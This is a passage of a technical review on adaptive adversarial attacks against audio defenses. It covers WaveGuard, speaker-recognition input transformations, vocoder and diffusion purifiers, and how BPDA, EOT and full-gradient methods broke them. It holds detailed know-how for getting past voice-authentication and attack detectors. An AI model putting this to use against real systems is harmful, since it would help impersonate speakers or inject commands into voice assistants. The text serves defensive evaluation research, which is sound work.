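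Tramèr and colleagues had used the same kind of loss against the temporal dependency detector. Hussain and colleagues weighted the two CTC losses equally, dropped the first term in practice, and ran 5,000 steps that each moved samples by 10 units. The attack lowered the limit *ε* only when both transcripts matched the target exactly.

The second loss requires a gradient through *g*. Hussain and colleagues began with the simplest form of BPDA, the straight-through estimator. It broke quantization and filtering with little noise, but it needed a lot of noise against down-sampling and didn't work at all against Mel and LPC. For these three transforms, they wrote differentiable versions and used them for the backward pass. The table gives the results on DeepSpeech. Distortion is the largest change to any sample, averaged over clips, and loudness is relative to the speech.

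| Transformation | Starting limit | Mean distortion | Loudness | Original clip gives exact target | Transformed clip gives exact target | Detector AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Down-sampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Quantization | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
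| Mel | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

Down-sampling, quantization and filtering all had AUCs below 0.5, so the two transcripts of an adversarial clip tended to agree better than those of a clean one. To evade filtering, the attacker needed only about 1 dB more distortion. The quantization result also supports the suspicion that the attack in earlier work by Yang and colleagues used more distortion than necessary. That attack moved samples in whole quantization steps and reached −9.5 dB on Common Voice. The straight-through attack needed only −36.7 dB, even though it faced much coarser rounding and had to fool the model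 with and without it.

The Mel and LPC transformations resisted attack far better. Compared with attacking undefended DeepSpeech, defeating them required noise with about 30 times the amplitude for Mel and 27 times for LPC. At −15 to −17 dB, a listener would plainly hear this noise.

### When the detector counts as broken

The Mel detector performed at chance in the last test, even though only 31 percent of the transformed clips gave the exact target phrase. This is possible because the detector doesn't require an exact match. Its threshold for Mel on DeepSpeech was a CER of 0.33. "Browse to evil dot com" has 22 characters, so the second transcript could have seven of them wrong and the clip would still pass. The transcripts of the transformed clips differed from the target by an average CER of 0.08, or about two characters in a phrase of that length.

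A voice assistant would act on the transcript of the original clip, which matched the attacker's target command exactly every time, so the Mel version stopped none of the commands at this noise level. It resisted 69 percent of the attacks only if success requires the transcripts of both the original and the transformed audio to match the target exactly.

However, the attack looked for quieter noise only after an exact match, so it kept the limit high for some clips that could already pass the detector. The 2,461 figure therefore probably overstates the noise an attacker needs. It is also oddly low, because the mean would have been at least 2,760 if the 69 percent of clips that failed the exact test had stayed at the limit of 4,000. Either some searches ended without using all the noise they were allowed, or some clips that matched during the search no longer matched when they were transcribed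 again.

The detector's accuracy at its fixed threshold suggests that it had begun to fail well before the limit reached 2,000. In the non-adaptive test against Carlini–Wagner examples, the Mel and LPC versions classified every clip correctly, both clean and adversarial. The adaptive tests used the same clean clips and thresholds, so any new errors should be missed attacks. At a limit of 500, Hussain and colleagues reported accuracies of 95.5 percent for Mel and 86 percent for LPC. Because half the clips were adversarial, the detectors missed 9 and 28 percent of the attacks, respectively. At 1,000, they missed 32 and 55 percent. Not all of the missed clips carried the exact target phrase, since only about a third to three-quarters of the original clips did at these limits. But an attacker who can choose among many recordings needs only one that works, and an AUC of 0.92 does not show whether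 such recordings exist.

### Robust representations or poor gradients

The attack's success against LPC depended heavily on the gradient. With the straight-through estimator, Hussain and colleagues raised the noise limit to 16,000 units, which made the noise louder than the speech, and the detector still caught every clip. As with the temporal dependency detector, an attack allowed that much noise should always succeed, so the problem was in the search. With a differentiable version of LPC, the attack defeated the same defense at 2,167 units.

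The straight-through estimator fails here because it assumes that the output waveform resembles the input sample by sample. That is roughly true of rounding, but Griffin-Lim can shift a frequency by half a cycle, which can turn a positive sample negative, and LPC replaces the source with noise. The speech may still sound similar, but the gradient at one output sample is almost useless for deciding how to change the corresponding input sample.

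A differentiable version removes that error but doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. The LPC version uses a linear regression and one pass through a filter. In the Mel version, the gradient has to pass back through every round of Griffin-Lim, and each round extracts a phase, which can change sharply when the magnitude is close to zero. Small errors can grow or fade over many rounds, and Athalye and colleagues listed exploding and vanishing gradients from repeated computation among the causes of gradient masking. Hussain and colleagues fixed the random noise in LPC so that the attacker would know it, but they described no similar step for the starting phases in the Mel version.

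The results for LPC and Mel fit this explanation. Mel, which has the more awkward gradient, looked more robust than LPC at every noise limit. If compact descriptions of speech had stopped the attack, LPC should have been at least as hard to beat, because it keeps 20 numbers per window and Mel keeps 80.

Hussain and colleagues did not report trying one obvious approximation. Mel inversion is designed to preserve the Mel spectrogram, even though it changes the waveform. An attacker could run the real transformation forward, compute the gradient at the ASR model's Mel features, and pass it back as though the features, rather than the samples, had stayed the same. The gradient would then bypass Griffin-Lim. This attack might fail because the inversion alters the features somewhat, but it would test the defense more directly.

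Experiments that keep the Mel spectrogram and change the inversion method also suggest that the inversion method matters. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) tested vocoders, neural networks that generate a waveform from a Mel spectrogram in one pass, as purifiers for DeepSpeech 2 under untargeted white-box attacks. At the highest noise level in one series, a vocoder called MelGAN lowered the WER only from 87.9 to 84.2 percent. Another, WaveGAN, lowered it from 85.6 to 39.2 percent. Both start from a Mel spectrogram, so the spectrogram can't explain the difference.

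WaveGAN also takes random noise as input, which Mehlman and colleagues noted changes the attacker's gradient at every step. EOT is the natural check for this, but they reported it only for a different defense, MelGAN with noise added to the spectrogram. Averaging five gradients there raised the WER from 52.4 to 63.3 percent. Without the same test on WaveGAN, some of its apparent strength may be gradient masking.

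The sharpest contrast between two adaptive attacks comes from speaker recognition. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses* (2021) tested a WaveGAN vocoder in front of a system that identifies 40 speakers. The attacker could change each sample by up to 1 percent of full scale, or about 328 units in 16-bit audio. The system's accuracy was 99.5 percent when the attack used approximate gradients from BPDA, but fell to 0.8 percent when it used exact gradients through the vocoder. Reporting only the first result would have made the defense look almost perfect.

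However, making a system name the wrong speaker is much easier than making it transcribe a chosen sentence, and one result for ASR favors the defense. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) put a WaveGAN vocoder in front of DeepSpeech 2 and ran a targeted attack on both together. Without a defense, the transcripts had a WER of 5 percent against the attacker's phrase. With the vocoder, and with gradients running through it, that figure was 93 percent, so the attack almost never produced the phrase. The attack still made the transcripts almost entirely wrong, raising the WER against the true transcript from 37 to 98 percent.

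That search used only 100 steps to find the phrase and 25 to hide the noise, compared with 5,000 in the WaveGuard test. Żelasko and colleagues also ran the experiment only on the smaller of their two ASR models, to limit computation. Rebuilding speech from a Mel spectrogram may still make targeted attacks on ASR substantially louder.

Hussain and colleagues gave a broader reason to expect this. An image attack has to produce one wrong label before and after a transformation, while an attack on ASR has to produce the intended character at every moment in both versions of the clip. But the attack on the temporal dependency detector also had to control several transcripts at once, and it needed only 1 dB more distortion. The added distortion seems to depend on the particular transformation, and the amount needed for Mel is still uncertain.

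### Later attacks tested against WaveGuard

A frequency-masking attack from 2021 got past WaveGuard without being designed to. The attack, described in *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2022), relies on loud sounds hiding quieter ones at nearby frequencies. It finds the hidden parts of a recording and either deletes them or raises them until a listener would just begin to notice. The words sound the same, but the ASR model may transcribe them differently. The attack is untargeted and doesn't use the model's parameters. The fastest version changes every frame and takes 2.5 seconds per clip, while slower versions first query the model to find the frames that matter most.

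WaveGuard's AUC against four versions of this attack was between 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing. Wu and Rajan did not say which of the five transformations they used. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the transcript at all, and the average WER was roughly 40 percent, so many words were still transcribed correctly. As with the universal attack, small mistakes leave little difference between the transcripts WaveGuard compares.

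In the same experiment, WaveGuard's AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was only 0.67, far below the 0.99 or more that Hussain and colleagues reported. The choice of target phrases probably explains much of the gap. To make the comparison even, Wu and Rajan used the garbled transcripts from their own attack as the Carlini–Wagner targets. Those transcripts resemble the original sentences, whereas Hussain and colleagues used unrelated commands. WaveGuard is therefore weak against attacks that change a few words, even when the attacker knows nothing about it. Changing a name or removing a "not" can do harm, but neither experiment tested whether an attacker could choose such a change and still escape detection.

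None of this is an adaptive break of the Mel version. Its designers appear to have run the most complete adaptive test of it. No well-known published attack optimizes through Mel inversion and defeats the detector with quiet noise, though one may exist in the large literature on audio attacks from 2024 to 2026. Other researchers have reused WaveGuard's transformations to strip protective noise from voice recordings.

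A later paper also overstates what the designers' distortion figures show. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which describes a system that uses adversarial audio to tell people from bots, says an attacker needs distortion above 2,000 to bypass LPC and the Mel-based transformation. The experiment showed only that about this much was enough for one attack, which kept searching for exact matches even though they weren't necessary to evade the detector.

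## Twenty-two input transformations tested for speaker recognition

Researchers had proposed filters much like WaveGuard's to protect speaker recognition. By 2022 they had published five input transformations and two forms of adversarial training, but had tested them only against a few attacks that did not account for the defense. Chen and colleagues collected 22 transformations and tested them under the same conditions, first with seven attack methods and then with attacks adapted to the transformations. Most of the transformations failed, and several that seemed to work had scored well only because the attacks were weak.

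### The transformations and the ordinary attacks

Fourteen of the transformations change the waveform. Four alter the samples directly, through quantization, added random noise, average smoothing or median smoothing. Three filter frequencies, through down-sampling, a low-pass filter or a band-pass filter. The other seven are the lossy codecs Opus, Speex, AMR, and AAC and MP3, each at constant and variable bit rates. A constant-rate codec uses the same number of bits for every second of audio, while a variable-rate codec uses more for passages that are harder to encode.

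The remaining eight are versions of feature compression (FeCo), which Chen and colleagues designed themselves. FeCo merges similar frames after the system converts the waveform into acoustic features.

Quantization and the codecs are not differentiable, so a gradient attack needs BPDA to get past them. Added noise and FeCo are random, so the attack needs EOT. The smoothing methods and filters are differentiable and deterministic, so they require neither technique.

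The target was an open-source system that picks one of ten enrolled speakers and identified 99.8 percent of 1,000 clean clips correctly. All attacks were untargeted, and most could change each sample by at most 0.002 of full scale, or about 66 units in 16-bit audio. Four were white-box attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the gradient.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and clips the perturbation to the limit after each one.
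- CW∞ runs the PGD search with a loss that Carlini and Wagner designed for images.
- CW₂ has no fixed noise limit. It minimizes the perturbation's power, and a setting called κ controls how clearly the wrong speaker must win.

The black-box attacks were FAKEBOB, Kenansville (the attack by Abdullah and colleagues that deletes faint components), and SirenAttack, which moves a swarm of candidate perturbations towards the best ones found so far. The table shows the system's accuracy against two attacks that were not adapted to the transformation.

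| Transformation | Differentiable | Random | Clean clips | PGD, 10 steps | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.8% | 0% | 19.8% |
| Quantization | No | No | 86.8% | 61.2% | 91.3% |
| Added noise | Yes | Yes | 89.2% | 77.8% | 95.4% |
| Average smoothing | Yes | No | 98.1% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Median smoothing | Yes | No | 83.9% | 21.3% | 71.5% |
| Down-sampling | Yes | No | 91.8% | 0.3% | 67.3% |
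| Low-pass filter | Yes | No | 96.9% | 0% | 54.3% |
| Band-pass filter | Yes | No | 91.0% | 0% | 58.5% |
| Opus | No | No | 88.6% | 17.4% | 87.5% |
| Speex | No | No | 93.8% | 7.2% | 87.9% |
| AMR | No | No | 96.8% | 6.4% | 94.2% |
| AAC, constant rate | No | No | 92.7% | 2.8% | 76.4% |
| MP3, constant rate | No | No | 96.4% | 0% | 71.1% |
| AAC, variable rate | No | No | 99.8% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MP3, variable rate | No | No | 99.6% | 0% | 32.0% |
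| FeCo (best version) | Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 16.3% | 85.5% |

Eight of the fourteen waveform transformations left accuracy below 3 percent against PGD, even though the attack was not adapted to them. They looked much better against FAKEBOB, which stops as soon as the system identifies the wrong speaker. Its clips barely cross the decision boundary, so a small disturbance can push them back. PGD continues past that point and produces more confident errors. Earlier researchers had tested quantization, median smoothing and down-sampling against FAKEBOB, and down-sampling and average smoothing against SirenAttack, which also stops early.

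### What the adaptive attacks broke

BPDA weakened quantization, and EOT got past the added noise, which had ranked first. The smoothing methods and filters also did worse once the attacker optimized through them. They did not do worse against SirenAttack at first, because the noise limit was too tight for it. With ten times the limit, its adaptive version cut accuracy from 43 to 0 percent with average smoothing, from 53 to 0 percent with down-sampling, and from 48 to 16 percent with the band-pass filter. Accuracy with the low-pass filter fell less, from 58 to 42 percent.

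An attacker may not need to query the defended system. *QFA2SR* (2023) describes an attack that builds adversarial clips on substitute models, and tests the seven waveform transformations other than codecs against it. Each transformation either failed to stop the attack or caused the system to reject too many genuine speakers. The transformations are meant to lower the scores of adversarial clips below the acceptance threshold, but they also lower the scores of genuine clips. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) still lists quantization, compression, smoothing, added noise and filtering among the methods for removing such perturbations.

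### The codecs that BPDA did not break

Chen and colleagues reported that BPDA could not circumvent the five constant-rate codecs, since FGSM, PGD and CW∞ did no better with it than without it. This does not show that the codecs are robust, because ordinary PGD had already reduced accuracy with them to between 0 and 17 percent, and a white-box attacker would do best to ignore the codec.

BPDA also made the CW₂ attack louder than it needed to be. With BPDA, CW₂ succeeded against constant-rate AAC and MP3 at signal-to-noise ratios of 32.7 and 34.7 dB. Without any defense, it succeeded at 53 dB, so the codecs seemed to force the attacker to use eight to ten times the amplitude. But a version that aimed for a more confident error without accounting for the MP3 codec fooled the MP3-defended system on 71 percent of clips at 42 dB.

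The cause is probably the approximation in the attack, since Chen and colleagues used the simplest form of BPDA. The constant-rate codecs changed the waveform far more than quantization or the variable-rate codecs did, and their output no longer lined up with the input in time, which makes the gradient misleading, as with WaveGuard's Mel inversion. Chen and colleagues suggested aligning the input and output or finding a closer approximation, but left both for future work.

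The test of cloned voices gives more direct evidence of bad gradients. A speech synthesis tool imitated the enrolled speakers and fooled the undefended system 96 percent of the time. The adaptive attacker then added a small perturbation meant to bring the cloned voice closer to the real one after the transformation. The perturbation lowered the success rate from 78 to 72 percent with Opus and from 80 to 71 percent with Speex.

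Variable-rate codecs were easy to defeat. Under CW₂, BPDA cut the accuracy with AAC and MP3 by 70 and 60 percentage points, with at most 4.1 dB more noise. However, the comparison with constant-rate codecs doesn't isolate the effect of a variable rate, because Chen and colleagues ran the constant-rate versions at only 15 and 24 kilobits per second, low in the ranges they tried. The variable-rate versions preserved the audio much better, so heavier compression may explain the difference.

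The black-box results were reversed. Querying the defended system helped FAKEBOB against constant-rate AAC, where accuracy fell from 76 to 23 percent, and against constant-rate MP3, where it fell from 71 to 54 percent. Against the variable-rate codecs, the adaptive version did worse than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues attributed this to sudden changes in the output as the bit rate varies, which make gradient estimates unreliable. A black-box attacker may not have access to the model without the codec, so this protection could matter in practice. But Chen and colleagues tested none of the several attacks they named that don't rely on smooth outputs, such as the boundary attack from image recognition.

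### Random defenses against black-box attacks

Added noise and FeCo failed against white-box attacks that used EOT or aimed for more confident errors, but both still worked against adaptive FAKEBOB and SirenAttack. FAKEBOB adds and subtracts the same noise pattern and compares the two losses, which were 0.40 and 0.44 in the earlier example. If the defense's own randomness shifts the loss by about 0.1 between queries, that difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

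Repeating each query averages out the randomness. With 100 repeats, a typical error of 0.1 in each loss shrinks to 0.01 and the difference becomes detectable, but the attack needs 100 times as many queries. FAKEBOB had at most 200 steps of 50 queries in this test, so the result shows that randomness defeats an attacker limited to that many queries, but not whether it would stop one who could make more.

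### FeCo and adversarial training

FeCo groups frames with similar features using k-means clustering. K-means picks some frames at random as cluster centers, assigns every frame to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its frames, and repeats the last two steps. FeCo then replaces each cluster with its average. In the best version, this shrinks one second of speech from about 100 frames to 20. Because the starting centers are random, the same clip can produce different features each time.

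Chen and colleagues first tried to undo this compression. In their Replicate attack, they made an adversarial clip for the undefended model and repeated each frame about five times, intending k-means to merge the copies back into the original frames. The frames came back almost unchanged, but in a different order. EOT worked better because it optimizes a perturbation to succeed across many clusterings, so the attacker doesn't need to predict any one of them.

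FeCo did best in combination with adversarial training, which solves

minimize over θ: average over clips of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters and *y* for the correct speaker. The inner maximization uses ten steps of PGD to find a damaging perturbation for each training clip. The outer minimization trains the model to identify the correct speaker despite the perturbation. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes earlier work in which this kind of training was the most effective defense tested, though it reduced accuracy on clean speech.

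The i-vector system doesn't support adversarial training, so Chen and colleagues switched to AudioNet, a neural network they trained on 251 speakers. They retrained it with each of six transformations built in and attacked the resulting models, averaging over 50 random draws when the transformation was random. The table gives accuracy.

| Training | Clean clips | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
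|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 95.7% | 53.8% | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial + quantization | 95.7% | 64.1% | 79.8% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial + added noise | 95.6% | 59.2% | 94.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial + average smoothing | 93.6% | 43.1% | 83.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial + median smoothing | 92.8% | 44.1% | 76.4% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial + down-sampling | 95.3% | 44.1% | 79.9% | 0.7% |
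| Adversarial + FeCo | 97.8% | 85.5% | 98.1% | 39.9% |

Three of the six transformations made the adversarially trained model weaker against PGD. FeCo appeared to add almost 32 percentage points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues then tuned the attack on 1,000 clips, raising the number of random draws per step to 275 and reducing the step size. Accuracy with FeCo dropped to 60.62 percent. Similar tuning lowered accuracy with adversarial training alone to 47.0 percent, so FeCo's advantage shrank to 13.62 points, which Chen and colleagues reported as their main result.

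They also reported that FeCo increased the computation the attack needed by two orders of magnitude, from 100 passes through the model to 27,500 (275 draws at each of 100 steps). But a white-box attacker runs these passes on their own computer, where the target system's operator can't limit or detect them.

### Robustness or a poor gradient

FeCo's remaining advantage may be partly real. Random clustering produces more varied versions of each training clip, which Chen and colleagues argued works like data augmentation. Accuracy on clean clips rose from 95.7 to 97.8 percent, which gradient masking can't explain. Accuracy under attack also leveled off as they increased the number of draws and steps, so a few more of either would probably not have strengthened the attack.

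FeCo's gradient may also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues called FeCo differentiable because software such as PyTorch can compute gradients through it, but they acknowledged that this use of the word isn't rigorous. Such a gradient can pass through the cluster averages, but it doesn't reflect the abrupt change in features when a frame jumps from one cluster to another. An attack therefore can't use the gradient to find these jumps.

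The CW₂ result also suggests that the attack searched poorly, for the same reason as with the temporal dependency detector. The attack had no fixed noise limit, yet with κ set to 1 the model still identified 96 percent of the clips correctly. Raising κ to 25 brought attack success close to 100 percent, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6 dB. That noise is audible, but an attacker may need less, because raising κ is a crude way to prepare for random clustering.

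A useful check would be to attack the trained model with FeCo removed. If accuracy stayed near 60 percent under plain PGD, the protection would come from the training. If it fell to 47 percent or lower, the protection would depend on FeCo's randomness and its hard-to-use gradient. The attacker could also use a smoother form of clustering for the backward pass, in which each frame belongs partly to several clusters.

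No well-known later attack has targeted the combination of FeCo and adversarial training. *QFA2SR* did not test FeCo. The project page for SpeakerGuard, the test software that Chen and colleagues released, still describes the combination as the most robust against adaptive attacks, but that ranking is based on their own attacks.

### Attacking four defenses end to end

The vocoder experiment on speaker recognition described earlier was part of a wider comparison. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues tested four ways to clean audio for the same 40-speaker system. Besides the vocoder, they used:

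- randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise
- a variational autoencoder (VAE), which squeezes the spectrogram into a smaller code and rebuilds it
- Defense-GAN, which searches for the closest spectrogram that a generative network can produce

The table shows accuracy under an iterative attack similar to PGD, at noise limits of 1 and 10 percent of full scale. Approximate gradients come from BPDA, and exact gradients are computed through the whole defended system.

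| Defense | 1% limit, approximate | 1% limit, exact | 10% limit, approximate | 10% limit, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 12.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Vocoder | 99.5% | 0.8% | 97.2% | 0.8% |
| Smoothing | – | 97.7% | – | 18.9% |
| Smoothing, then VAE | 94.5% | 94.2% | 63.1% | 19.1% |
| Smoothing, then vocoder | 96.9% | 86.7% | 95.5% | 14.4% |

Defense-GAN's search prevents exact gradient computation, but attacks using approximate gradients still reduced accuracy to as low as 2.8 percent.

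The VAE and vocoder added little or nothing to smoothing against exact gradients. Smoothing itself looks strong at the lower limit, but the attack was weak. Joshi and colleagues appear to have used only seven steps in the main tests. When they used 50 or 100 steps, even approximate gradients cut the accuracy of smoothing with the vocoder to between 70 and 78 percent. Chen and colleagues, who had broken the added-noise defense with EOT in their own tests, also criticized Joshi and colleagues for not handling the noise's randomness properly.

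Smoothing was also much less practical for speaker verification. Without an attack, smoothing and the vocoder together raised the equal error rate from 2.2 to 21.3 percent. Under attack at the 1 percent limit, it reached 49.5 percent, close to guessing. In the identification test, adversarial training against perturbations of up to 1 percent of full scale also lowered accuracy on clean speech, from 100 to about 75 percent, and accuracy under attack was 39 percent. Some later defenses for speaker verification use diffusion models in place of the vocoder, and the same question about exact gradients applies to them.

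### FraudWhistler's adaptive test

*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses transformations to detect attacks on speaker recognition, much as WaveGuard does for speech recognition. It distorts a clip in six ways: quantization, a codec, added noise, reverberation, removal of random stretches of time, and removal of random frequencies. It then measures how much each distortion changes the speaker's similarity score. A one-class support vector machine, a classifier trained only on clean speech, flags clips whose scores change in unusual ways.

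Wang and colleagues chose the six distortions partly by testing fifteen candidates against an adaptive attack. Smoothing, filtering and resampling did badly because the adaptive adversarial clips gave more stable scores than clean speech did. Added noise performed best. Griffin-Lim, the algorithm behind WaveGuard's Mel inversion, separated adversarial clips from clean speech better under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one. The adaptive attack relied on BPDA, so a bad gradient could explain this result too. They rejected Griffin-Lim because it was too slow.

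Against attacks that ignored the detector, they reported an accuracy of 98.7 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for WaveGuard. Their figure also includes adversarial clips that the detector missed but that failed to fool the speaker recognition system. The detector alone caught 86 to 94 percent of adversarial clips, depending on the task, and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of clean ones.

The adaptive attack tried to make the original clip and all six distorted versions match the target speaker:

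minimize ℓ(x + δ, t) + Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ(dᵢ(x + δ), t), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every sample

Here *t* is the target speaker, *dᵢ* is one of the distortions and *cᵢ* is its weight. The attack used BPDA for quantization and EOT for the four random distortions. It succeeded about 75 percent of the time once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 15 dB.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless reported 84 percent accuracy in the worst case. The figure comes from comparing the detector with 31 volunteers who each listened to 60 clips. As the noise grew louder, the volunteers got better at recognizing adversarial clips and the detector got worse. The two were equally accurate at 84 percent, and Wang and colleagues assumed that people would catch the louder attacks. But an attacker who sends a file to a bank's automated system may face no human listener. All 60 clips also appear to have been adversarial, so a volunteer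 who called every clip adversarial would have scored 100 percent, and the study couldn't measure how often people would mistake clean recordings for attacks.

The attack could also have been stronger. Its loss contains no term for the classifier, which uses differences between scores. An attacker could penalize those differences directly or include the classifier's output, which is differentiable. The published algorithm also doesn't match the formula. It distorts the original recording and adds the perturbation afterwards, so the perturbation never goes through the distortion. It then updates the clip using only the last gradient, although the text describes summing all of them. These may be errors only in the write-up, but if the code contained them, the attack was much weaker than the one the formula describes.

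## Cleaning audio with diffusion models and neural codecs

The vocoder that Joshi and colleagues tested as a defense for speaker recognition withstood attacks that used approximate gradients but not attacks that used exact ones. Researchers have since replaced the vocoder with diffusion models, which generate audio or images by removing noise in many small steps. Exact gradients through those steps are hard to compute, so an attack that approximates them may fail even when the defense is weak.

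### How AudioPure works

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, presented AudioPure, which adapts an image defense called DiffPure. A diffusion model has a forward process that gradually buries a clip in random noise, and a neural network that learns to reverse it. After *n* forward steps, the clip is

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

where *z* is Gaussian noise and ᾱₙ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as *n* grows. If ᾱₙ is 0.9996, for example, the speech keeps 99.98 percent of its amplitude and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 of full scale. That is ten times the largest change the attacker could make to any sample in the main AudioPure tests.

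To generate new audio, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and runs every reverse step. AudioPure starts from the incoming clip and goes only part of the way:

1. It adds the amount of noise that corresponds to step *n* of the forward process.
2. The network estimates the noise in the clip, and AudioPure subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. It repeats this until it gets back to step 0.
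3. It converts the cleaned waveform to a Mel spectrogram and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

The added noise should drown out the attacker's much fainter perturbation, and the diffusion model, which was trained on clean speech, should then restore the speech without it. Wu and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial audio closer together. The proof doesn't establish how much noise is enough, and the noise also erases speech. They settled on three of the 200 diffusion steps in DiffWave, a pretrained model. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining.

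### The claimed robustness

The main test used recordings of the ten spoken digits. The attacker knew the whole defense and could change each sample by up to 0.002 of full scale, the same limit Chen and colleagues used for speaker recognition. A second version of PGD limited the total energy of the perturbation instead. The table gives accuracy, including for a variant that cleans the spectrogram rather than the waveform.

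| Defense | Clean clips | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Energy-limited PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Average smoothing | 100% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure on spectrograms | 99% | 92% | 71% | 49% | – |
| AudioPure on waveforms | 97% | 89% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

AudioPure beat adversarial training by 13 points against the 100-step attack, though it did worse against FAKEBOB. It was also much weaker on a second dataset, which has four keywords and 100 test clips. Its accuracy there was 91 percent on clean clips and 61 percent against an attack of only ten steps.

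When Wu and colleagues checked their attack, accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps and barely changed when they averaged gradients over more random draws. These results suggest that the attack was as strong as it could be with the gradients it used, but they can't show that those gradients were correct.

Another of their experiments gives a reason for doubt. With ten diffusion steps instead of three, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell only from 67 to 63 percent when the perturbation limit was raised to eight times its usual value. The heavier diffusion noise may have drowned out even the larger perturbations, but the attack may also have failed to find perturbations that would have worked.

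Randomized smoothing can certify an answer without relying on the quality of any attack. It classifies many noisy copies of a clip, here 100,000, and calculates how large a perturbation would have to be to change the majority vote. Wu and colleagues used AudioPure's diffusion model to clean the copies and certified correct answers for 40 percent of clips against any perturbation of about the size allowed in the energy-limited test. This version needs far more noise than the three-step defense, and it certified only 45 percent of clips as correct even with no attack.

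### Why the gradients are hard to compute

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe three obstacles to attacking a diffusion purifier: memory, vanishing or exploding gradients, and randomness.

Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every diffusion step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. For a batch of 16 small images, five steps needed 14.5 GB and twenty needed 38.8 GB, and DiffPure uses hundreds.

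The chain rule also multiplies the effects of all the steps. If each step shrank the gradient by 5 percent, less than 1 percent of it would remain after 100 steps. If each step enlarged it by 5 percent, it would grow more than a hundredfold.

The purifier draws new noise on every run, so an example that fools the classifier once may fail the next time. Kang and colleagues therefore keep attacking images after the classifier gets them wrong, so that it is less likely to classify them correctly on later runs.

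DiffPure and AudioPure both handled the memory problem with the adjoint method, which treats the reverse process as a differential equation. Starting from the cleaned clip, the method solves a second equation in the opposite direction, recomputing the intermediate clips and computing the gradient as it goes. Memory use stays constant because the method doesn't store them. But computers solve these equations only approximately, so the recomputed clips can drift from the ones the defense produced, which makes the gradient less accurate.

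AudioPure probably didn't need this method. It runs only three steps, which ordinary backpropagation could likely have handled on a large graphics card. A gradient that shrank by 5 percent per step would still have 86 percent of its size after all three.

### What better attacks did to the image defenses

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) tested whether the adjoint method gives attackers good enough gradients. They replaced it with direct backpropagation through a shorter surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The surrogate fits in memory, and its gradient is close enough to guide an attack on the full defense. They used this gradient for 200 PGD steps, averaging it over 20 random draws at each step.

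DiffAttack computes gradients through the full purification process, one step at a time. It runs the purifier once, saving only the intermediate images, then recomputes each step when it needs that step's gradient. This took 3.9 GB of memory for 1,000 steps. To counter vanishing gradients, Kang and colleagues also added a loss at intermediate steps. At each noise level, a good purifier's partly cleaned image should resemble the partly noised image from the forward process. The attack pushes the two apart, which spoils the reconstruction without requiring every gradient signal to come from the classifier.

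The table compares the accuracy of image defenses under the earlier attacks and under the stronger ones. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger images in a thousand.

| Test | Defense | Earlier attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | Adjoint gradients | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim, CIFAR-10 | GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
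| Kang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | Adjoint gradients | 70.6% | 46.9% |
| Kang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Step-by-step diffusion purifier | BPDA | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Kang and colleagues, ImageNet | DiffPure | Adjoint gradients | 40.9% | 28.1% |

Using different methods, the two groups arrived at almost the same figure for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. DiffPure had looked better than adversarial training, which reached about 65 percent in the same setting, but after these attacks it was clearly worse. Lee and Kim also found that putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it less robust, cutting its accuracy from 69 to 58 percent in one case.

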